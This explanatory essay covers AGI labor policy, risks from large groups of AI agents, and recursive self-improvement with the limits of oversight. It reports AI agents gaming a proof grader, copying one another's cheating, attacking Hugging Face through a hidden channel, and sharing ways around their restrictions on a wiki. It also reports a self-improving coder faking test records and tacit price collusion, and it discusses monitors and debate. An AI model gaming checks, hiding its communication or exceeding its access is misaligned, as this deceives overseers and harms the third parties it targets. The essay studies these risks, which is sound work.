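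A research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, tests twenty-four labor, welfare and tax measures against disruptions that range from mild shocks to a theoretical economy without human labor. It uses an automated method in which several agents evaluate the measures. A phased "least regret" strategy scores best, built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. These scores are organized judgments about policies, many of which no country has tried under such conditions, so they are weaker evidence than a trial would be.

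Under a negative income tax, people who earn less than a certain amount receive money from the tax office. Suppose the full payment is $20,000 a year and shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned, reaching zero at earnings of $40,000. A translator whose earnings fell from $60,000 to $10,000 would receive $15,000 and have $25,000 in total. She would escape the worst poverty but have less than half her former income.

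Such a policy would do well across many scenarios. If AI causes little disruption, few additional people qualify and the extra cost is small. If disruption comes in waves, payments rise with each one, and officials don't have to establish whether a person lost her job because of AI. Industrial policy is less suited to repeated waves, because a government has to choose industries to support and the next wave may disrupt those industries.

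Funding a negative income tax is the harder problem, because governments that rely heavily on taxing wages would lose revenue in the same years that claims rose. On the extreme path that Korinek and colleagues describe, a quarter of labor's share of income moves to the owners of capital by 2030, so the program would have to draw much more of its money from profits or consumption than current systems do.

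## Misinformation, manipulation and collusion among large groups of AI agents

Besides replacing workers one job at a time, large numbers of cheap agents could become superintelligent together, a route to ASI that Genewein calls "improving agent coordination". Groups of agents can also go wrong in ways that a single agent can't.

### How a group of agents could be superintelligent

Genewein and colleagues compare a large group of AI agents to a research institute, which can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. The agents split a problem into parts, pass each part to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, and combine the results. Dividing the work also gets around the limits of a single model, such as how much text it can work with at once. A tightly organized group, such as a company staffed entirely by AI, might act as what philosophers call a group agent,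 with aims that differ from those of its members.

Large organizations are hard to run from the center because nobody can talk to thousands of people at once. If each manager can work closely with ten people, an order needs five steps to reach 100,000 employees. If each step loses a tenth of the meaning, only 59% of it arrives. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. The employees might also be copies of one program, which would make it easier to keep them working toward the same goal. But a mistake at the center would reach all of them as quickly as an order would.

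Agents could also coordinate through a market, with nobody in charge. Each would buy and sell services for its own purposes, and prices would direct effort to where buyers valued it most. Superintelligence might then come from a very fast economy that nobody designed as a single system and that perhaps no participant understands as a whole. Genewein and colleagues don't expect one form of coordination to prevail everywhere. They want to know which form arises in which circumstances, and how people could influence that.

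Human groups do better than individuals partly because many people can work at once and partly because they know different things. Today's AI groups benefit mainly from working at once. Their "specialists" are often one general model given different instructions, and the essay treats it as an open question whether such similar agents can contribute much to one another. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups will bring dramatic gains in capability.

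### What more agents add

The June report cites several studies of how performance changes as a group grows, including work by the philosopher Toby Ord. Clark (2026) describes Ord's main results in the research newsletter *Import AI 475*. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they worked at the same time, the group could in theory finish in half the time.

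More generally, Ord found that running ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. n agents perform as well as one agent with n^λ times the tokens, where λ is between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. If λ were 1, the agents wouldn't get in each other's way. The result for four agents fits a λ of 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. Economists use a similar measure for teams of researchers, called the "stepping on toes" parameter.

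| Number of agents | Equivalent tokens for one agent, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3× | 5× |
| 1,000 | 27× | 125× |
| 1 million | 729× | about 16,000× |
| 1 billion | about 20,000× | about 2 million× |

The last rows extend Ord's rule a very long way, so they are only illustrations. Even so, they suggest that the forecast billion-fold increase in agents would bring less than a billion-fold benefit. The benefit may be smaller still, because one agent's gains from extra tokens level off.

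Some of the loss comes from agents duplicating each other's work, and some from communication. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while a thousand form almost 500,000. With a central coordinator, the agents need far fewer connections, but every message has to pass through the coordinator.

With a λ of 0.5, a million agents would finish a job in a thousandth of the time a single agent would take, but use a thousand times as many tokens. If costs fall fourfold a year, using the group would cost as much in five years as using the single agent does today. Until then, very large groups make sense mainly for people who are in a hurry and can afford them. Attackers and traders are obvious examples, and their work also leaves other people the least time to check what the agents are doing. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because the value he found makes groups useful enough for AI to speed up AI research.

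### How false information spreads

Genewein and colleagues ask how people could protect networks of agents from persuasion cascades and "Byzantine" influence. "Byzantine" is a computer science term for members of a network that send false or contradictory messages.

Misinformation can start by accident. Suppose an agent misreads a company's revenue and saves the wrong figure in a shared database. A second agent uses the figure in a forecast. A third finds it in the database, sees that the forecast agrees with it, and reports that two sources confirm it. A person who reads the report can't easily tell that both sources come from the same mistake.

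Most testers would call an agent reliable if it gets 99% of its steps right, but a chain of 100 such steps has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. Agents can check each other's work, which helps as long as they tend to make different mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

An attacker can also plant the falsehood. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes traps left in web pages or databases for agents to read. An agent that trusts the page may follow hidden instructions in it or repeat its claims to other agents. Those agents then receive the claim from another agent, not from an unfamiliar website. A developer could train every agent to be suspicious of websites and still miss this weakness, because it depends on how much agents trust one another.

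### Manipulation

An agent can influence others without telling them anything false. Suppose each of 100 agents will break a rule once it has seen a certain number of others break it. The first agent needs to see none, the second needs to see one, the third needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first agent's example leads the second to break the rule, their two examples lead the third to break it, and eventually all 100 do.

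If the agent that needed to see one other agent break the rule needs to see two instead, the first agent breaks the rule and nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model of this kind to explain why similar crowds can behave so differently. A tester who examined each agent alone would find 99 agents obeying the rule and one breaking it in both groups. An attacker who understood the group would need to control only the few agents that start the cascade.

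Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, is concerned about agents that act without human oversight and follow instructions from other agents. He says in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact* that their arrival on the mass market creates a new class of risk. Google DeepMind and several partners have announced a $10 million fund for research on this risk.

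Agents could manipulate people too. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI politician that could talk to every voter, as an example of how AI could do without layers of bureaucracy. It could also give each voter a different argument or promise, and few voters would compare them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a capable system might persuade the people who approve agents' actions, or send them too many requests to examine properly. A reviewer who gets 60 requests an hour can spend a minute on each, but at 6,000 an hour that falls to 0.6 seconds.

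### Collusion

Competing agents can collude against their customers without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by monitoring the market.

Suppose two agents sell the same service, which costs $6 to provide, for $10. Each makes 50 sales and $200 in profit a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it gets all 100 customers and makes $300 a day until the other matches the cut, after which both make $150. If the other takes a week to match it, the cut earns an extra $700. If the other matches it within a minute, the cut earns an extra 7 cents and then loses $50 a day. Agents that react quickly therefore soon learn to keep prices high.

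An auditor who looked at either agent alone would find a sensible rule to match the competitor's price and not start a price war. The harm comes from both agents following this rule without any secret agreement, so searching their messages wouldn't reveal the problem either.

Collusion could also affect oversight if developers use some agents to check others' work. Genewein and colleagues say that AI referees and whistleblowers would need protection against collusion and persuasion cascades. A referee that shares a model with the agents it checks may find a shortcut acceptable for the same reasons they do, even if nobody has asked it to overlook it.

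### The experiment with cheaters and whistleblowers

Genewein and colleagues draw on an experiment by six Google DeepMind researchers, which is also the subject of the DeepMind Institute essay *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems, from simple ones to unproved conjectures, to 100 agents that all used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and hadn't set out to test for cheating.

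Each agent had its own mathematical persona and computing environment. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, and an automatic grader checked them. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organizers would detect and reject any attempt. In practice, only the grader enforced the ban. The agents could also send complaints to the organizers, but nobody read them until the run ended.

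In the first 57 minutes, the agents legitimately solved 37 problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader that let agents replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The system added the false proofs to the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Its pace had nearly doubled as the problems got harder, so someone watching the totals might have noticed something was wrong.

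Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the agents:

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the instructions and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

The agents that switched to cheating had seen false proofs pass without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing to cheaters, and one wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" A problem closed permanently once any agent had an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on one and then lose it to a cheater that had made almost no effort.

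The whistleblowers had no instructions to police the others. Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents that the proofs were fake, and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organizers restored fair conditions. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw could be exploited but didn't use it, posted a public warning, reported the problem and left. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes. None of this stopped the cheating, because no agent could challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalize the agent that had submitted it.

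The five converts are the clearest evidence that testing agents one at a time isn't enough. If a tester had offered them the same shortcut before the others cheated, they would have refused it. All 100 agents also used the same model, so a general assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been little help in predicting which copies would cheat, object or notice nothing.

The Next Web reports that the behavior appeared again in independent runs, but the evidence is still a case study of one model in a setting that strongly rewarded speed. The percentages would probably change with a different model or different rules for awarding credit. At least one whistleblower, prover-phi, suspected that the problems were a test of the agents' alignment. If others suspected this too, 24% may overstate how many agents would object during ordinary work.

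### Giving agents institutions

The researchers didn't think repairing the grader would be enough, because agents could look for the next flaw faster than people could fix the last one. They compared the library to a shared pasture or fishery, drawing on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage such resources. Successful communities tend to have rules that members help make and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offenses. The researchers proposed similar institutions for agents, along with communication channels that people can monitor.

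Genewein and colleagues repeat the researchers' view that such mechanisms could have contained the cheating. This is plausible, since whistleblowers outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14 among the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, and would have won a majority vote among those agents to remove a proof. But the researchers didn't test this. Cheaters could also have voted to remove genuine proofs, and the 62 agents that had noticed nothing might have believed whichever side wrote to them first.

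Some developers already give groups of agents formal procedures. Anthropic ran 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. This procedure gives agents a formal channel for objections, which the mathematics experiment lacked, but it also makes the arbiter an attractive target for persuasion.

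### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents

In mid-2026, agents running at OpenAI attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes material from OpenAI's security conference talk about the attack. The agents created a hidden message board inside an internal software system and began to call themselves a "swarm". In its written reasoning, one agent justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it".

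The converts in the mathematics experiment gave much the same reason as the OpenAI agents, although researchers had built them a public board and a library, while the OpenAI agents had to make their own channel. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acts as it does, but finding similar justifications in two different settings makes it harder to dismiss peer influence as a product of one experiment's design.

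A milder case had occurred in mid-June. According to Clark, researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task involved looking things up on the web, and they weren't supposed to write anything there. They used the wiki to ask for answers, combine their results and share ways around their restrictions. Their activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and says it is working on a framework for when and how to disclose such cases.

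Genewein and colleagues see a pattern in recent incidents and think they are probably not isolated bugs. Developers give a group of agents a goal, an automatic evaluator and a lot of computing power. When the usual methods fail, the agents begin to coordinate and try other approaches, sometimes through channels nobody intended to provide. The evaluator was built for the behavior its designers expected, so it may not detect what the agents are doing.

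Forbidding agents to communicate therefore looks like a weak safeguard. The DeepMind researchers point out that the channels that spread the cheating also let other agents discover it and object. Clark likewise suggests giving agents a shared system that people can watch, since agents tend to improvise one anyway. But agents could still use a hidden channel, and those evading a restriction have the most reason to do so. Developers would need to monitor the official channel and any other system where an agent could leave a message.

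### AGI assembled from lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, think groups of agents could matter before any single system reaches AGI. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, a stricter standard than the June report's. AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills.

They give the example of a group of agents writing a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyze trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. The group can produce an analysis that none of its members could produce alone. If enough such groups form across enough kinds of work, the network as a whole could do what an AGI does.

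The argument is largely economic. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers have a reason to build specialized ones. Standard protocols let these agents find and hire each other. On this account, the network should grow slowly while connecting agents remains costly, and perhaps very quickly once it becomes easy.

A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognize. Developers test a new model before they release it, but nobody releases a network of agents, and it could become much more capable overnight if somebody introduced a better program for assigning tasks. The authors suggest tracking which problems groups can solve that their members can't, and looking for "intelligence cores", clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. The patchwork might also include people. The authors would still count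 it as AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks.

Bratton and colleagues start from almost the same prediction but are more hopeful. They place societies of agents in a long history, from the first multicellular organisms to human culture, in which the major transitions were highly social, and they expect the next leap in intelligence to be social too. They think people have to learn to organize, govern and live within these networks. The comparison with biology also supports some of the worries. A body works only because it can usually stop cells that multiply at the expense of the others, and cancer develops when it can't. Evolution had a very long time to develop those controls.

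### Safeguards for an economy of agents

Like the DeepMind experimenters, Tomašev and colleagues focus on the rules under which agents deal with each other. They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Bariach and Harry Law also argue that developers can't secure safety one model at a time and that it will depend on the world the agents share.

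The market would be a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents could reach the outside world only through channels that people define and monitor. Each agent would have an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legal owner. A permanent record of its actions would let investigators trace harm to the decision that caused it. If activity suddenly surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow particular agents or, in the worst case, pause all nonessential activity.

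Other rules would change the agents' incentives. An agent might have to leave a deposit before taking on important work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose that an honest proof takes ten minutes, a false one takes one minute, and each is worth one point. If cheaters who are caught lose only that point, cheating earns more per minute than honesty unless the chance of getting caught is above 90%. If they also lose a deposit of ten points, honesty earns more once that chance is a little over 8%, so oversight can discourage cheating even if it misses most of it.

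Small fees could deter behavior that does harm only in large quantities. If every message cost a hundredth of a cent, an agent that sent a million offers to wear down its competitors would pay $100, while one that needed 20 messages for an ordinary purchase would pay a fifth of a cent. Another proposal is to charge agents that fill a shared database with redundant material, which makes accurate information harder for other agents to find. The more closely a new entry resembled existing, verified ones, the higher the fee would be. Because repetition is sometimes useful, the fee would have to vary with the task.

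The proposed defense against collusion is to search the market's records for signs such as circular payments or supposedly independent agents that fix prices together. This should work better for explicit deals than for the two sellers who match each other's prices, because competitors' prices also move together when their costs change.

The authors recognize that no single measure would be enough, and hope that each layer will catch what the others miss. If each of four layers independently missed one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 would get through all of them. But if the agents, the AI judges and the monitoring programs all relied on similar models, the same deception might fool every layer, and the share that gets through could be much closer to one in ten. Using different models for oversight is therefore at least as important as adding another layer.

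Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because visible transactions are easier to regulate than the hidden workings of one mind. The Hugging Face incident weakens this argument, since those agents communicated where nobody was expected to look. The sandbox would have to enforce visibility continually.

The sandbox also has to be useful, but agents create economic value by affecting the real world, and every channel they use to do so is a possible way out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the sandbox idea, suggests that high-risk industries might require testing in a sealed environment while low-risk ones might not. It treats an unplanned, open economy of agents as the default outcome.

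Owners would therefore have to choose a supervised market over an available unsupervised one, even though safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues propose certificates that would let safer agents charge higher prices, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Customers will pay the higher price only if they stand to lose something from an unsafe agent's mistakes, so the proposal's rules on legal liability and insurance matter as much as the market's design.

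## Self-improving AI and the difficulty of evaluating superhuman work

Agents that can trade and negotiate could also do the research that produces better agents. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI), the last of the essay's four routes to superintelligence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

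People use the term RSI for two different things. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, reserve it for a system that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Others use it whenever AI helps people build AI. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, some observers see this weaker kind as the first stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as the use of ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

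### How AI can improve AI

According to the Japanese news site GIGAZINE, Genewein describes two forms of the self-improvement loop. AI can improve the design of AI systems, including their architectures, learning algorithms and chips, or it can produce better data for training them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example of the first. It uses Gemini to write programs, tests each one automatically, and modifies the best ones to get the next batch. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, gives the company's figures for AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule jobs that frees about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up one matrix operation in Gemini by 23%, which cut the training time of the affected models by about 1%.

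That 1% speedup creates a weak feedback loop, since Gemini helped to train Gemini faster. If every round made the next round 1% faster, the pace of research would take about 70 rounds to double. Training a frontier model costs so much that saving 1% is still worth a lot of money.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program from 2017, is the historical example of the second form. Its predecessor AlphaGo had started from records of human games, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself. At each turn, its network identified promising moves, and a search looked several moves ahead to find out which worked. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the program trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

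Language models can produce training data in a similar way. Suppose a model solves a typical problem one time in five. In ten independent attempts, it will get at least one right answer 89% of the time. A developer who can identify the right answers can train the next model on them, and that model will start from a higher level. If the developer can't identify them, four fifths of the training data would be wrong. Genewein and colleagues think it is plausible that AI is already improving its successors' data, through "thinking" models that reason at length before they answer.

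Most work, unlike a game of Go, doesn't produce a clear winner that shows whether an AI did well, so developers pay for artificial substitutes. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, already worth about $10 billion, that hires experts to turn their jobs into training exercises. For instance, a specialist in company buyouts designs a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, where an AI agent practices. According to invertedpassion, agents now help with every part of this process. They can make the exercises much cheaper to produce, but somebody still has to decide what counts as doing the job well.

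### When improvement speeds up

Whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let A be the amount of research work that AI systems can do. In the simplest case, A grows in proportion to its size:

dA/dt = kA

A grows exponentially at a rate set by the constant k, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If A doubles every year, it will be about 1,000 times as large after ten years.

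In a stronger feedback loop, the growth rate itself rises as A rises:

dA/dt = kA^(1+e), with e above zero

Each doubling is now shorter than the last by a factor of 2^e. When e is 1, each takes half as long. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, so in the model infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and the moment when A becomes infinite is the mathematical meaning of "singularity". People also use the word more loosely. Axios' August 2026 article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity".

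No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation has to stop applying at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any finite system to slow well before then, making the curve S-shaped. The practical effect depends on how far A rises before growth slows.

The main force in the other direction is that good ideas get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

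Economists usually add this effect to the model with two numbers:

dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

The first, λ, is the "stepping on toes" parameter, which accounts for duplicated work. Ord put it at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of AI agents, though nobody knows whether his estimate holds for AI research. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the useful research effort grows by a factor of 2^λ, while the effort needed for the same percentage improvement grows by a factor of 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

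The table shows one case each way, and the balance between them, with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes twelve months.

| β | What happens | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Progress accelerates | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | Growth is exponential | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | Progress slows | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |

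In the first case, A reaches infinity in the model after 7.7 years. In the slow case, A still grows about 1,000-fold in twenty years, so research could slow down throughout that time and still transform AI within one career.

The three cases also look very similar at the start. Their first three doublings take a total of 32, 36 and 42 months respectively, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a few years of benchmark scores.

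Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of model to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, which is λ divided by β in the model above. If this number is more than 1, fully automated research would accelerate even if developers bought no more chips. Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in software that it could well be more than 1. But researchers' computing power was also growing very fast during that time. If they needed the extra power for their experiments, better software alone would achieve less than the record suggests.

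The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of an intelligence explosion have given far too little evidence for the kind of growth they assume. He points out that ideas get harder to find, and that in areas such as computer chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption".

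Thorstad's objection is strongest against the claim that acceleration would continue long enough for AI to far surpass human abilities. It is weaker against a burst of faster progress lasting a few years. Genewein and colleagues do not choose between these outcomes. They say that AI has only just begun to automate AI research and that nobody knows when the frictions will set in. Kavukcuoglu also told his interviewers that the loop might keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns.

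### Work that is too good to check

GIGAZINE reports that Genewein also sees a danger that the self-improvement loop's outputs could become so good that even large groups of people can't easily assess them. Evaluation methods would therefore have to improve quickly.

Some good work is easy to check. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a computer can verify in minutes once it is written in Lean. AlphaEvolve's programs are also easy to compare for speed, because anyone can time them. For work like this, a system could become far more capable than any person without becoming harder to evaluate.

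Superhuman work becomes hard to evaluate when its value appears only later or depends on judgment. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won, so the experts learned within hours that they had been wrong. If an AI system proposed an equally strange reform of a pension system, people might have to wait thirty years to find out whether it was a very good idea or a serious mistake.

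An ASI would by definition be too capable for people to check such a proposal by working out the answer themselves. Under the June report's standard, repeating one of an ASI's larger results could take 20,000 experts ten years. People would have to find a test that takes less work or rely on the system's own explanation.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. The paper is based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers.

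Some results in AI research are easy to measure, such as how fast a model trains or how many test questions it answers correctly. It is much harder to measure whether the model is honest, or how it would behave in a situation nobody has thought to test. A self-improvement loop improves whatever its evaluator can score, so a loop without human guidance would probably improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety. Better safety evaluation would then be urgent even if the overall pace were modest.

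### How errors build up in the loop

An evaluator can also become less useful without changing. Suppose an automated laboratory tries 100 changes to a model, and 10 of them help. The evaluator approves all 10 but also approves 5% of the other 90, so about 31% of the changes the laboratory adopts are worthless or harmful. A few years later, good ideas are harder to find, and only 2 changes in 100 help. The same evaluator approves those 2 and about 5 of the other 98, so about 71% of the adopted changes are worthless or harmful.

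The problem might not show up in the laboratory's figures. Suppose each new model appears 20% better than the last but is actually 15% better. After ten generations, the developers will believe the models have improved about sixfold when they have improved about fourfold. If the developers base their safety precautions on tests that overstate the models' honesty or reliability, they will trust the tenth model much more than they should.

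The problem gets worse when each model helps judge its successor. If an evaluator gives confident answers slightly higher scores, the model it trains becomes more confident, including when it is wrong. If developers then use this model as the next evaluator, it is likely to reward confidence even more. AlphaZero's training loop didn't have this weakness because the winner of each game depended on rules that no version of the program could change.

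Experimental evidence indicates that training can exploit an evaluator's weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then asked people to judge the models' answers under time pressure. The training made the answers more convincing without a matching improvement in accuracy. People became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

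Something similar happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built in 2025. It rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. It raised its score on a set of real programming tasks from 20% to 50%, but in some runs it also faked records of tests it had never carried out. The researchers caught this by comparing the records with what the program had actually done. That comparison would be much harder if the program did thousands of things a minute that no person fully understood.

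A mistake in the evaluator is harder to correct in a self-improvement loop than in ordinary product testing, where a company can withdraw a bad product it has approved. If a laboratory discovers a faulty test five model generations later, it has to work out which of its models, data and evaluators depended on that test, and it may have nothing reliable left to check them with.

### Using AI to judge AI

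If people can't check the work alone, AI could help them. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight. In its simplest form, one model criticizes another's work and a person decides whether the criticism is right. Suppose an AI system has translated a 500,000-line program. A reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours. If a second system points to line 212,000 and explains what goes wrong there, the reviewer may need ten minutes to check that criticism.

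A critic can be wrong too, or say nothing about a flaw it has found. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei therefore proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy for both.

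Debate can also make a long argument manageable. If one of an argument's 1,024 steps is wrong, the critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds only one step is left. The judge has to assess only that step instead of following the whole argument.

The best-known experiment is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while two language models that could read them argued for different answers and supported their claims with quotations. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The most encouraging result was that judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, since persuasiveness could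 have helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer just as much.

But these judges lacked information rather than ability, since any of the human judges could have answered the questions by reading the story. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks that year, it clearly helped weaker AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On mathematics, programming and other tasks without such a text, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Superhuman work is more like these tasks, since the judge may have every document and still not understand the work.

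*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, is more directly relevant to a self-improving loop. It studies chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The paper estimates how often such oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead on Elo, the chess rating scale. A player with that lead should win about ten games in eleven. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and about 10% in a game where the stronger model hid a flaw in a program. Both rates fell as the gap widened. The games were simple, so the numbers may not transfer to real research, but even 52% is far too low for a safeguard that has to work every time.

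Debate also has a known theoretical weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can construct an argument so complicated that neither side can find the false step, even though both know the conclusion is suspicious. Halving the argument then fails in the first round, because the honest debater doesn't know which half to choose. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain assumptions about how arguments depend on their parts, but those assumptions may not hold for the questions people most want answered.

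Like the AI referees in the previous section, the two debaters may share a blind spot or cooperate against the judge. Amplified oversight seems useful for extending human judgment somewhat, but the experiments so far don't show that it can keep up with a system that improves every few months.

### How far AI has automated its own research

Reports from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether the self-improvement loop has started. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on one of its newest models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

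Yet in November, Kavukcuoglu named RSI as a key reason for Gemini's recovery after months of falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that AI agents now control part of the computing power for Gemini research and use it to run their own experiments. But he said that Google hasn't fully automated the research. He added that the team had chosen the successful research directions six or seven months earlier, which suggests that people made many of the decisions behind the recovery.

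Anthropic's figures are more dramatic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. In a September 2026 post, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic says of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

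METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, found in an independent report of 5 November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at about twice their historical rate since October 2025. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though with substantial uncertainty.

These figures differ partly because increasing code output doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Suppose writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast. If the other half takes as long as before, research overall is about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to what METR's numbers imply for AI's contribution, a pace of 1.8 times the historical rate. If coding took only a fifth of the time, the same tools would speed up research by just 21%, and a company could truthfully report that programming had become much faster without significantly accelerating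 research overall.

The agents' abilities are also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarizes an internal OpenAI study. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and DeepTech gives the March figure as 23%. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. Someone who looked only at the training-run checks would think that automation was nearly complete.

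METR also tracks "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from 20 November, estimates that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks whose goals someone has already set for the agent.

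Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which AI agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human researchers' method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the gains from the researchers' method. This result comes from one method in one test, so it can't establish how agents would do across AI research.

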